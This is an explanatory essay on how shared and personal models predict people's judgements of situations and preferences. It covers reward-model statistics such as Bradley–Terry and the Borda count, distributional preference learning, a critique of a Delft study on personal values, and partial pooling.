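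One safeguard is to analyse random data of the same size and keep only the dimensions that explain more variation than the corresponding dimensions in the random data. Li and colleagues used this method to reduce their 21 psychological scores to three summary scores, which they describe as only weakly interpretable. They didn't apply it to the harm ratings.

A stricter test is to hide some of the ratings, fit the dimensions to the rest and see whether they help predict the hidden ones. Even then, a passing mood can look like a lasting difference. If Ruth is tired and marks down every noisy evening in one session, her hidden ratings will show the same pattern as her other ratings, so it is better to fit the dimensions to the first round of ratings and use them to predict a second round at least a week later.

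A dimension that passes this test would give a partly shared model the structure it needs. But it wouldn't help predict the judgments of someone who has answered no questions, unless that person's setting on it can be estimated from a known trait.

### Predicting which situations will divide people

Sometimes it is enough to know that people will disagree, without knowing who will take which side. Homayounirad and colleagues tried to predict such disagreement for the arguments that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues collected. They used the eight most common values and four raters who had labelled many of the same arguments. They counted an argument as divisive for a value if the four raters didn't all give the same answer.

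One approach was to predict each rater's labels and check whether the predictions differed. This identified divisive arguments with F1 scores of .25 to .36 (out of 1), below the .51 from random guessing. Models trained directly on whether the raters had disagreed scored .65 to .80.

Predicting each rater separately is a difficult way to find disagreement because a mistake about any one rater can look like disagreement. Suppose a model predicts each of four raters' yes-or-no labels correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. When all four raters agree, its predictions will match only about 66 per cent of the time, so it will wrongly flag about a third of the undisputed arguments.

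The comparison also favoured the direct models. Homayounirad and colleagues used paraphrases to make divisive and undisputed arguments equally common in the direct models' data, but they couldn't do this for the models of individual raters. F1 tends to be lower when the cases a model has to find are rare. If only one argument in five were divisive, tossing a coin would score about .29 instead of .51, and the best model of individual raters would beat the coin. One careless click is also enough to make an argument look divisive, and the researchers acknowledge that such noise can be confused with real differences in interpretation.

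Predicting disagreement is most useful when someone can follow it up with a question. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for arguments that are likely to divide raters, and prompting moderators of public debates to ask participants about those arguments. Advice software could suggest a dinner without asking if nearly everyone would enjoy it, but check with Daniel before suggesting cards. If it can't ask him, knowing that card evenings divide people isn't enough, because he could be on either side.

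## What a shared model learns when people differ

A shared model has to make the same prediction for someone who loves card evenings and someone who dreads them. That prediction depends on how researchers score the model's errors, because training adjusts the model to get the best average score.

Suppose 100 people rate a crowded party and a quiet evening at home on the slider from −10 to 10. Sixty of them enjoy parties and dislike quiet evenings, so they give the party 8 and the quiet evening −8. The other 40 do the reverse.

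### Means, proportions and majority answers

If the researchers train on these ratings and score each prediction by its squared error, the model learns the mean. For any prediction c,

average squared error = variance of the ratings + (mean − c)²

The model can't change the variance, so its best choice is to make c equal to the mean. That is 1.6 for the party and −1.6 for the quiet evening. Under Kola and colleagues' cut-offs, both predictions count as "does not affect", which is wrong for all 100 people. (Scoring errors by their plain size instead of their square would give the median, which is 8 for the party.)

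Researchers who train on labels usually use log loss. The loss for one answer is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the label the person chose. If the model gives "promotes" a probability of q for the party, its average loss is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln (1 − q)

The average loss is lowest when 0.6 / q = 0.4 / (1 − q), so q = 0.6. The loss is then 0.67, compared with 0.98 for a model that predicts 90 per cent. A model trained with log loss therefore learns the proportions in which people answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses log loss for this reason, along with the Brier score, which applies squared error to probabilities and has the same property.

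Many researchers replace the individual answers with the majority label before training. The party is then labeled only "promotes", just like a party that all 100 people would enjoy, and the model learns to predict that label with near certainty.

| Training data and score | Party | Quiet evening | People whose labels it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, squared error | 1.6 (does not affect) | −1.6 (does not affect) | None |
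| Everyone's labels, log loss | 60% promotes, 40% demotes | 40% promotes, 60% demotes | 60, if it must pick one label |
| Majority labels | Promotes | Demotes | 60 |

The last two models are 60 per cent accurate overall, but they are always right for the 60 party-lovers and always wrong for the other 40 people. Adding answers from another million people with the same mix of tastes wouldn't change this. You also can't see this split in the overall figure, because a model would score the same 60 per cent if everyone loved parties and hated quiet evenings but clicked the wrong label 40 per cent of the time.

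### The ceiling for a shared model

The best accuracy that any shared model can reach follows from the same reasoning. For one situation, a model that predicts a given label is right for the share of people who chose that label, so it does best by predicting the commonest one. Its ceiling over many situations is the average of those largest shares:

ceiling = average over situations of (share of people who give the commonest answer)

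If 95 per cent of people give the most common answer about a wedding, 80 per cent about a dinner and 60 per cent about a party, a model that predicts the same answer for everyone can be right at most (95 + 80 + 60) / 3 ≈ 78 per cent of the time. Improving the model can't raise this ceiling, but describing the situations better might. For example, if some people disliked the party only because they imagined loud music, saying there was none would bring their answers closer to everyone else's.

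The formula needs the true shares, and estimating them from a few raters per situation makes the ceiling look too high. Suppose 60 per cent of people would say "promotes" and researchers ask three. All three agree 28 per cent of the time, and otherwise they split two to one. The largest share therefore averages 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 2/3 = 0.76, so the estimated ceiling is 76 per cent when the true ceiling is 60. With five raters, the estimate would still be 70 per cent.

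The choice of correction can decide whether a model seems to have any room for improvement. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied 57,828 texts, each labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people. With the labels grouped into seven categories, estimates of the unavoidable error ranged from 26 to 39 per cent, depending on the correction. A widely used model had an error rate of 39 per cent, so it could have had considerable room for improvement or none. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the model's errors were unavoidable.

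If a shared model has a ceiling of 60 per cent, personal models couldn't recover all of the other 40, because some of the disagreement comes from people answering the same question differently at different times. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) measures the lasting differences between people by how much more often two people disagree with each other than one person disagrees with herself. This again requires each person to answer the same question more than once.

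### Learning from choices between two options

People often find it easier to choose between two options than to rate each one. Companies train chatbots this way. Raters pick the better of two answers, and the company uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

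Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. Training finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

The model assumes that everyone shares the same scores and departs from them only by chance. It scores the party 0.41 higher than the quiet evening whether 60 people always choose the party and 40 never do, or all 100 choose it 60 per cent of the time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores.

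With three or more options, mixed preferences can also change the order. Let A be a party, B dinner at a good restaurant and C the same dinner at a slightly worse one. Of 100 people, 55 rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. Researchers ask everyone which option they prefer in every pair.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
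| A (party) | – | .55 | .55 | .55 | 0.99 |
| B (good restaurant) | .45 | – | 1.00 | .725 | 1.52 |
| C (worse restaurant) | .45 | 0 | – | .225 | 0 |

The model ranks B first and predicts that 37 per cent of people would choose A over B, but 55 per cent do. More data wouldn't correct this, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three results.

### The Borda count

Bradley–Terry scores rank options in the same order as their average win rates if people compare every pair equally often and each option can have any score. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise a small change to its score would improve the fit. If one option has a higher score than another, the model predicts that it does better against every other rival and wins more than half of the comparisons between the two. Its predicted average win rate is therefore higher,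 and so is its actual one.

Ranking by average win rate is an old voting rule called the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. In the example, A gets 55 × 2 = 110 points, B gets 55 + 45 × 2 = 145 and C gets 45. Dividing by 200, the most points possible, gives the win rates in the table.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the match holds when choices depend on "hidden context", anything that affects people's answers but that the model doesn't see, such as who is answering. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that people's choices actually followed the model.

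Putting B first is defensible, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring compromises over options that divide people, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. But B's lead depends on which other options are on the list. Without C, A would win by 55 to 45. Adding C, a slightly worse version of B, puts B ahead because everyone prefers B to C. This matters for chatbots, whose candidate answers are often near-copies of one another.

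Researchers' choices can also reverse the result. If they replaced the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, A would win both its contests and come first. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that the match with the Borda count may fail when people compare some pairs more often than others. In this example, A would come first if nobody compared B with C. Raters could change the order too. If the 55 party-lovers falsely said they preferred C to B, the win rates would become .55 for A, .45 for B and .50 for C, and A would come first.

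Real reward models also can't set each option's score freely, because they calculate scores from the text. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model with this restriction can score answer A above answer B even when every rater prefers B.

Choices also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but the few who need the grant need it badly. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20 per cent of users who need it and −1 point to each of the other 80 per cent. A model trained on ratings with squared error would learn an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 and include the information. A model trained on choices would leave it out, because 80 per cent of users choose the answer without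 it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Their remedy is to have the model predict a distribution of scores for each option instead of one number. One version predicts a mean and a spread, and another predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. Training still maximizes the probability of the observed choices. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the model's input is affecting people's judgements.

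Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They did not tell the model which criterion applied to which pair. They used the means and spreads of the scores to estimate how much of the variation came from the answers themselves. The share was 89 per cent when they trained the model on the helpfulness half, 77 per cent on the harmlessness half and 53 per cent on both together, so the method detected the mixture.

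They also scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted distribution, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by another. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, this reduced how often the version with several possible scores rated the harmful reply higher, from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent. The figure for an ordinary single-score model was 25.1 per cent. Advice software could similarly avoid evenings that a sizeable minority would hate. But the hidden difference here was between two sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than differences between people.

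*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a harder test. In two datasets, raters clearly disagreed about 39 and 24 per cent of the pairs of chatbot answers, often because one answer was longer or more technical. The researchers then measured how well models could tell disputed pairs from undisputed ones, where guessing scores .50. On the first dataset, a Bradley–Terry model trained on everyone's choices scored .44. Such a model can express disagreement only by giving two answers similar scores, and those similar scores did not indicate where people disagreed.

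The mean-and-spread method of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored .55, but it identified the preferred answer only 53 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for Bradley–Terry. Zhang and colleagues improved both figures, to .62 and 66 per cent, by using ties and the strength of preferences, and by allowing for people who judge similar answers similarly. This last change helps in cases like the restaurants, where people may differ widely about dinners but all prefer B to C. A model that treats the scores for B and C as independent would wrongly predict that many people prefer C.

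Choices alone also can't determine the size of the spread. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They prove that adding two yes-or-no labels to each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar, is enough to determine the size. In their experiments, however, other AI models supplied these labels, so the spreads may partly reflect how those models label answers. Collecting ratings from people is more direct because researchers can see how widely the ratings vary.

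A mean and a spread still describe two opposed camps badly. The party ratings have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 7.8, and a bell curve with those values makes 1.6 the most likely rating, even though nobody gave that rating. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model that can predict distributions with several peaks, and the model did so more often for answers that divided raters. Even a perfectly accurate distribution wouldn't show which camp Daniel is in.

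### The best case for a shared model

A shared model can still be the best choice, even when people differ. It averages out slips and passing moods, which may be why average profiles did so well in the location-sharing study. It also needs few ratings from each person. If 1,000 users each rate ten evenings, a shared model can learn from 10,000 ratings, while a personal model for Daniel can learn only from his ten.

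It may also predict Daniel's answers better than another user's answers would. When 60 per cent of people enjoy a party and 40 per cent don't, two people chosen at random give the same label 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time, whereas a shared model is right 60 per cent of the time. The model's advantage is general. The chance that two people match is the sum of the squared shares, and this can never exceed the largest share. The same holds for ratings, as the earlier figures of .37 for two people and .61 for the best shared model showed. (A friend who knows Daniel well is a tougher rival than a random stranger.)

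This case is weakest for someone like Daniel, who regularly sides with the minority, because the model's errors about him don't cancel out over many evenings.

### Evidence on what pooling hides

Three recent studies try to show what researchers lose when they pool people's answers. All three find a real effect, but their main figures are partly a result of arithmetic.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used 20,148 social media posts. Three raters had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about nearly half of the posts. For 43 per cent of the disputed posts in the test set, raters disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on majority labels, one on the proportions of raters who chose each label, and one with a separate output for each of 106 raters.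 They averaged the third model's predictions across raters.

| Training data | Accuracy, undisputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Proportions | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate raters, averaged | 83% | 55% | 50% |

They conclude that no training method can repair the damage and that researchers must change how they collect labels. The drop in accuracy is weak evidence for this, because the majority of three people is often not the majority of everyone. Suppose 60 per cent of all possible raters would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive. When three of them split two to one, the majority says "hateful" only 60 per cent of the time, so a model that always predicted the most common answer among all raters would score just 60 per cent on such posts. The test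 of separate raters averaged their outputs, which pooled them again, so it didn't test personal prediction either.

Training on the proportion of raters who chose each label made the model less confident when it was wrong, without lowering overall accuracy, as one would expect with log loss. This result comes from one dataset and one type of language model. No rater labelled the same post twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual raters being inconsistent. Muhumuza and colleagues argue against carelessness as an explanation, because raters who chose different labels highlighted much the same words to justify them.

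Pooling people's judgements can hide answers that most of them would accept, as well as hiding disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether people would accept more than one answer. Twenty Malaysians judged AI-written replies to 107 prompts about local matters, such as which language a private company should use. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three replies as acceptable or not. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. On those prompts, a system that keeps only one reply would discard at least one other that most of its judges accepted.

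But people accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65 per cent. If each judgement were an independent draw at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have at least two acceptable replies. The observed 79 per cent therefore shows that these people were easy to satisfy, and needn't reflect the different cultural viewpoints that Chua and colleagues emphasise. They also didn't train a reward model, which could give two acceptable replies similar scores instead of discarding either. Their better point is that raters who must choose between two replies can't say that both are fine. Someone who prefers the party to dinner may likewise enjoy either.

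In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more answers per item. For each of 500 pairs of replies to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, 25 people said which reply they preferred and how strongly. The researchers then correlated the average preference with the difference between the two replies' scores from each of six existing reward models. The best model's correlation fell from .40 across all pairs to .17 among the 325 most disputed. Four others fell from between .16 and .25 to between 0 and .11, and the sixth was close to zero even across all pairs.

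Some of this fall would happen even if the models were equally accurate on disputed pairs. When people are evenly split, their average preference is near zero, so the averages for disputed pairs vary less, which lowers the correlation. If these averages were half as spread out as those for all 500 pairs, a model's correlation would fall from .40 to about .21 even if its errors stayed the same size. The correlations also fell for the ordinary language models and AI judges in the study. That fits this explanation but doesn't rule out a real weakness in how reward models handle disputed replies.

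Jiang and colleagues chose the average as their standard because they wanted to know whether models recognise replies that people like equally well overall. A reward model could match that average perfectly and still mispredict many of the 25 individual ratings that make it up.

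## Testing a shared model on individuals: the Delft study

Kola and colleagues at Delft University of Technology trained a shared model on many people's judgements of how situations had affected their own enjoyment of life. Its predictions were correct for 72 per cent of new situations. When they tested it separately against the judgements of eight other people, its accuracy averaged 53 per cent. They concluded that people judge these effects subjectively and that software should learn from its own user. Kayal and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, though only for location sharing.

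The drop is large, but the eight people also did a different task from the people whose answers trained the model, so personal differences may explain much of the drop or very little of it.

### The situations and their eight characteristics

The situations came from the group's 2020 study, in which 150 people each described two social situations from the past few days. After checking the answers, the researchers kept 283 situations, most of them described in a sentence or two. One participant described a slightly confrontational talk with a boss that ended with both of them clear about what the job required. Participants also used the slider from −10 to 10 to rate how each situation affected a list of values, and the researchers converted these ratings to the three labels. The 2022 study used only enjoyment of life, because the situations affected it more often than any other value.

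The model's input is the writer's answers to a questionnaire about eight psychological characteristics of the situation, not the description itself. Rauthmann, Gallardo-Pujol and colleagues introduced these characteristics, known by the acronym DIAMONDS, in 2014 as a way to describe any everyday situation, much as personality traits describe people. The questions below follow the wording in *Principles of Situation Research* (Rauthmann, Sherman and Funder, 2015).

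| Characteristic | Question |
|---|---|
| Duty | Does something need to be done? |
| Intellect | Does the situation call for deep thinking? |
| Adversity | Is someone under open threat? |
| Mating | Is there sexual or romantic interest? |
| Positivity | Is the situation pleasant? |
| Negativity | Do negative things taint it? |
| Deception | Is someone being deceptive? |
| Sociality | Can people socialise or form relationships, or do they need to? |

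These characteristics can reveal similarities between situations that look quite different. Helping a child with a school project and attending an important work meeting involve different people, places and activities, but both may score high on duty and intellect. Kola (2022) reports in the dissertation *Enabling Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents* that, in the 2020 data, such situations tended to promote helpfulness and capability, while situations high in adversity tended to demote safety. With only 283 examples, a model can also learn more easily from eight scores than from free text.

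### Scores for writers and readers

Kola and colleagues trained four kinds of model on three-quarters of the situations and tested them on the rest, about 71. One was a decision tree, which sorts situations with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether positivity is above a certain score. The others were a random forest and XGBoost, which each combine many trees, and a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small neural network.

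The researchers then recruited eight readers among university employees and through social media. The readers saw the written descriptions and chose one of the three labels for each. The researchers used the same trained models to predict the readers' labels, still with the writers' questionnaire answers as input.

| Model | Writers | Readers, average | Readers, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 72% | 53% | 42–61% |
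| XGBoost | 67% | 54% | 46–64% |
| Random forest | 66% | 53% | 44–62% |
| Decision tree | 57% | 50% | 44–56% |
| Random guessing | 34% | 34% | 31–37% |

If the readers' scores also come from those 71 situations, the neural network matched the writers on about 51 of them, the closest reader on 43 and the most distant reader on 30. Each of the four trained models did worse on every reader than on the writers, though in one case by only a percentage point.

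The 72 per cent probably overstates the model's accuracy a little. The researchers chose the best of four models on the same test situations they used to report its score, which favours a model that got lucky. Its lead disappeared with the readers. Even without that problem, a score of 72 per cent on 71 situations is compatible with a true accuracy from about 61 to 81 per cent.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline. A more useful one is a model that always predicts the most common label, which would score well if, say, most situations promoted enjoyment. Kola and colleagues don't report this baseline, but their figures for random guessing allow a rough estimate of how common that label is. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct, and for random guesses it equals the label's share of the answers. They averaged precision over the labels, weighting each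 label by its share, so the expected result is the sum of the squared shares. Three equally common labels would give .33, and the reported figure is .41. If .41 is the exact sum, the most common label makes up between 45 and 56 per cent of the writers' answers.

This estimate is rough because the figure comes from a small number of guesses. But if the readers' labels were similarly uneven, always choosing the most common label would have scored around 50 per cent. So a model that averages 53 per cent on the readers may have learned almost nothing about which situations they consider enjoyable.

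### Training a model for each reader

Kola and colleagues next built a personal model for each reader with active learning, a method in which the model chooses the examples it learns from. Their version, called uncertainty sampling, worked as follows:

1. Train a neural network on ten situations with the writers' labels.
2. Use it to predict a label for every other training situation.
3. Find the prediction with the lowest probability and look up the reader's own label for that situation.
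4. Add this label to the training data, retrain the network and go back to step 2.

Suppose the network gives a dinner a 90 per cent chance of promoting enjoyment. For the card evening, it gives "promotes" 40 per cent, "demotes" 35 and "does not affect" 25. The next question is about the card evening, because the answer is more likely to change what the network has learned.

Kola and colleagues allowed 200 questions per reader, which covered nearly all the training situations. The personal model became more accurate than the shared one for seven of the eight readers, and accuracy levelled off after about 70 answers. They take this as a sign that the method finds the most informative situations. But they don't compare it with asking about randomly chosen situations, and accuracy might have levelled off just as early that way. Uncertainty sampling can also waste questions, because the situations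 with the least certain predictions may be ones the reader would label differently on another day.

A personal model can also improve without learning anything about a person's tastes. If Daniel answers "does not affect" to most descriptions because he uses "promotes" only for memorable evenings, a model can gain accuracy by predicting "does not affect" more often. Comparing the model's accuracy with that of always predicting each reader's most common label would reveal this.

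Beating the shared model is also weak evidence for personalisation here. Both models were tested on a reader's labels, but the shared model had learned from writers, while the personal model had learned from a reader, apart from the ten starting situations. Any general difference between writers and readers would give the personal model an advantage, even if all eight readers had identical tastes.

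### Why differences between people should not lower every score

The study was based on the hypothesis that a model trained on many people does worse on an individual if people are subjective. But the test set also contained the judgements of dozens of different writers, so if they differed in taste, those differences had already lowered the score to 72 per cent.

A shared model's accuracy on a group is the average of its accuracies on the members, weighted by how many labels each supplied. In the party example, the overall accuracy of 60 per cent combined 100 per cent for the party-lovers with 0 per cent for everyone else. Individual scores vary around the overall score because people differ, but they can't all be below it.

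If the readers had resembled the writers and done the same task, we would expect some of them to score above 72 per cent and others below. If each had an even chance of either, all eight would score below it only once in 256 times. This calculation is too simple, because the readers judged the same situations and the 72 per cent is itself uncertain. But luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 19 points between the writers and the average reader, so something must have made the readers as a group harder to predict.

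### What else changed

One change was from first-person to observer judgements. The writers knew how their evenings had felt, while the readers had only a sentence or two to go on. The readers' question also mentioned both "your perspective" and "the user", which left unclear whose enjoyment to judge. For the talk with the boss, a reader could either guess whether the writer's relief outweighed the unpleasantness or imagine having that boss herself. Two readers with the same tastes could easily give different labels, and neither label might match the writer's.

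The input matters at least as much, because in the original test the same person supplied both the characteristics and the label. Positivity largely reflects whether the situation was pleasant, so the model was partly predicting one answer about enjoyment from another given by the same person in the same survey. If Daniel had written about the card evening, his low positivity score would already have shown that he disliked it. The 72 per cent is therefore the result for a shared model that receives personal information about each situation.

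For readers, the model used the writer's scores for the situation. If Ruth wrote about the card evening and Daniel read her description, the model had to predict Daniel's label from Ruth's high positivity score. It would probably get his label wrong even if everyone's enjoyment depended on the characteristics in exactly the same way.

Advice software could face the same problem. In *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents*, Kola, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2021) consider it intrusive to ask users about the characteristics of every situation, so they propose predicting those characteristics from facts such as the setting, the other person's role and how long the two have known each other. Unless those facts capture how Daniel feels about losing at cards, the predicted positivity will be roughly what an average person would report.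 A model that relies on that prediction may perform more like it did on the readers than on the writers.

Smaller changes, such as replacing the slider with labels, could have contributed. Readers who finished the survey also judged 283 situations, compared with only two for each writer, and may have become careless. Because no reader labelled the same description twice, we don't know how consistent each reader was or how accurate even a perfect personal model could have been.

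Kola and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They call the work exploratory, say that using the writers' characteristics may add noise, and want to see the results replicated for other values. They suggest that this noise explains why some personal models were less accurate than others. They attribute the shared model's worse performance on the readers to subjectivity, but the same noise could explain that too.

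### How far people agree about the characteristics

The Delft researchers defend the input by arguing that different people see much the same characteristics in a situation. They cite the 2014 work that introduced DIAMONDS, which found an average correlation of .64 between people who rated written descriptions of other people's situations. If they are right, the writer's scores are a fair substitute for the reader's.

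As with Cronbach's alpha, it matters whether .64 describes single raters or an average of several. Kola and colleagues call it a correlation between the ratings of different users, which suggests single raters, but they don't say how it was calculated. In their own summary of the 2014 results, Rauthmann and colleagues write that raters "substantially agreed" but give no figure. If .64 were the reliability of an average of four raters, the correlation between two of them would be only .31 (.64 / (4 − 3 × .64)).

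Even on the favourable reading, predictions could be much less accurate when the model uses the writer's scores instead of the person's own. Suppose a model's predictions correlate at .70 with Ruth's enjoyment when it uses her own scores for the characteristics. Predictions based on the writer's scores correlate at .64 with those based on hers, and contain no other information about her enjoyment. Their correlation with her enjoyment is then .70 × .64 = .45. If there were two equally common labels and the ratings followed a bell curve, accuracy would fall from about 75 to about 65 per cent. Accuracy would fall even though nobody in the example needs a personal model, since the same rule predicts everyone's enjoyment from their own scores.

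The .64 figure also measures agreement between raters who had all read the same description, while the Delft input came from someone who was there. Writers know things that they left out, so a writer and a reader may agree less than two readers do. The figure is also an average over eight characteristics, some of which have little to do with enjoyment. Agreement on positivity and negativity, which matters most here, could be higher or lower.

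*Toward a Research Agenda for the Study of Situation Perceptions* (2018) proposes having many people rate many situations on several characteristics, so that researchers can separate the shared part of the ratings from the personal part. Applying this method to positivity, the model's main predictor of enjoyment, would show how much the positivity ratings depend on who gives them.

### The missing control

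A simple experiment would separate differences among the readers from the general difference between readers and writers. Researchers would train a model on the labels of seven readers, test it on the eighth, and compare it with the eighth reader's personal model, repeating this until each reader had been the eighth. Both models would use the same input and test situations, and both would learn from readers, so a general difference between readers and writers could no longer favour the personal model.

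| Accuracy on the eighth reader | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The seven-reader model does much better than 53% and about as well as the personal model | Most of the drop came from switching from writers to readers, and one model could serve all eight |
| The seven-reader model stays near 53% and the personal model does clearly better | The readers differ from one another in ways that a model can learn |
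| The seven-reader model improves, but the personal model does better still | Both explanations are partly right |
| Neither does much better than 53% | The writers' characteristics are poor input, or the readers are inconsistent |

The seven readers would supply about 1,480 training labels and the eighth only about 210. The comparison would be worth repeating with 210 labels drawn from the seven, to see how much the result depends on the amount of data. Differences of a few points would mean little with 71 test situations, so researchers should also rotate which situations they hold back until they have tested on all 283.

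An even simpler check, which needs no model, is to take the seven readers' majority vote on each description and count how often the eighth reader agrees with it. If the vote predicts the eighth reader's judgement 80 per cent of the time and the seven-reader model only 60, the readers largely agree and the characteristics are the weak point. Researchers could also compare how often two readers agree with how often a reader agrees with the writer. If readers agree with each other much more often, the change from writers to readers matters more than differences among the readers.

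All of this is possible with existing data. Kola, Isufaj and Jonker (2022) published the descriptions, the characteristics and the labels from both writers and readers in *Data and Code for Manuscript Predicting How Social Situations Affect Personal Values*. A researcher could also give a language model the descriptions themselves, as Li and colleagues did with requests to an AI assistant, so that the model and the readers would have the same information.

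Some questions can be answered only by collecting new data from people. If readers also rated the eight characteristics, researchers could feed those ratings to the original shared model. If its performance recovered towards 72 per cent, that would mean that people mostly differ in how they see a situation, and that one model could predict for all of them if it were given each person's view. Having the same readers label the situations again would show which of their differences last.

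No one appears to have published the control or a replication. Kola's dissertation, from November 2022, has a chapter on the 283 situations but none on the eight readers. 4TU.ResearchData, which hosts the files, lists three citations for all of Kola's datasets combined. Research on social norms has far more data. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, 2022) compared ways of personalising predictions on 210,000 judgements by 13,000 people. But those people were judging conflicts described on social media, so the results can't show whether readers agree about how a situation affects someone's enjoyment of life.

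## Predicting one person's judgements from a few answers

The personal models in the Delft study needed about 70 answers from each reader before their accuracy levelled off. Few people would answer 70 questions before getting any advice from an app. A model can work with fewer if it combines a user's answers with what it has learned from everyone else's.

### Mixing one person's answers with everyone's

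Suppose people give card evenings an average of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and Daniel gives one a 3. A shared model would estimate his view of card evenings at 5, and a model that used only his own answer would put it at 3. Partial pooling gives something in between:

estimate = w × (Daniel's own average) + (1 − w) × (everyone's average)

w = T / (T + S/n)

T is the variance between people's lasting views of card evenings, S is the variance of the noise in a single answer, and n is the number of answers Daniel has given. In the earlier example, the person-by-situation variance gives T = 0.9 and the occasion variance gives S = 0.8. After one answer, w is 0.9 / 1.7 = .53, and the estimate is .53 × 3 + .47 × 5 = 3.9. After five answers that also average 3, w is 0.9 / 1.06 = .85, and the estimate is 3.3. This calculation assumes all card evenings are alike. If they vary, the variation adds to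 S and lowers w.

The formula balances two errors. Daniel's own average contains noise with a variance of S/n, while everyone's average ignores how he differs from other people, which costs T for a typical person. The expected squared error of the mixture is

w² × S/n + (1 − w)² × T

and the formula gives the w that makes this as small as possible.

| Number of answers | Error using own average | Error using everyone's average | Error with partial pooling |
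|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

Pooling halves the error when there is one answer and makes almost no difference when there are 20. It also means researchers don't have to choose between a shared and a personal model in advance. If people hardly differ, T is close to 0 and everyone gets nearly the same estimate. If they differ a lot and answer consistently, w is close to 1 even after one answer. *PEBS* (2026) uses this method to adjust reward models to individual raters, and traces the formula to work by Henderson in 1975 and Morris in 1983.

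### People far from the average

Pooling reduces the average error, but it can increase the error for someone unusual. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the condition for this. With the best w, it simplifies to

(real view − everyone's average)² > 2T + S/n

After one answer, the right-hand side is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so pooling makes predictions less accurate on average for anyone whose real view is more than 1.6 points from the average. If views follow a bell curve, that is about 9 per cent of people. Daniel is one of them if his real view is 3. His expected squared error is then 1.11 with pooling and 0.80 without it. After five answers, the errors are 0.21 and 0.16, so the difference shrinks quickly as he answers more questions.

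Unusual people are harder to predict in practice too. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets of text ratings. For each rater, they measured how often other people rated the same text differently. When this measure was one standard deviation higher, squared error was higher by 2.5 per cent of the scale's squared range, which would be 0.9 on a seven-point scale. Some of the raters who often differed from others may have had unusual views, and some may have been careless.

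More surprisingly, the methods did not predict significantly better for people who had supplied more answers. This is only weak evidence that extra answers are useless, because Lowmanstone and colleagues compared people who had answered a lot with people who had answered little, and the two groups may differ in other ways. To find out how much extra answers help, researchers would have to hide some of a person's answers and see how much worse the predictions for that person become.

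### Borrowing from similar people

Partial pooling moves the estimate of Daniel's judgements towards the average of everyone's, while collaborative filtering, which is common in film and shopping recommendations, moves it towards the judgements of people who have given similar answers to his.

Suppose Daniel has never rated a card evening, but he has rated several other evenings that Maya and Ruth also rated. His ratings correlate at .8 with Maya's and at .2 with Ruth's. Maya rated the card evening 2 points below the general average and Ruth rated it 1 point above. Weighting each of them by their similarity to Daniel gives

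(.8 × −2 + .2 × 1) / (.8 + .2) = −1.4

so the prediction for Daniel is 5 − 1.4 = 3.6. A real system would use many more people. It would also have to treat the similarities with caution, because two people can easily agree about three or four evenings by luck.

Another version uses hidden dimensions. Other people's ratings determine each evening's weights, so Daniel's few answers only have to determine his own settings. Some personalised reward models for chatbots work this way.

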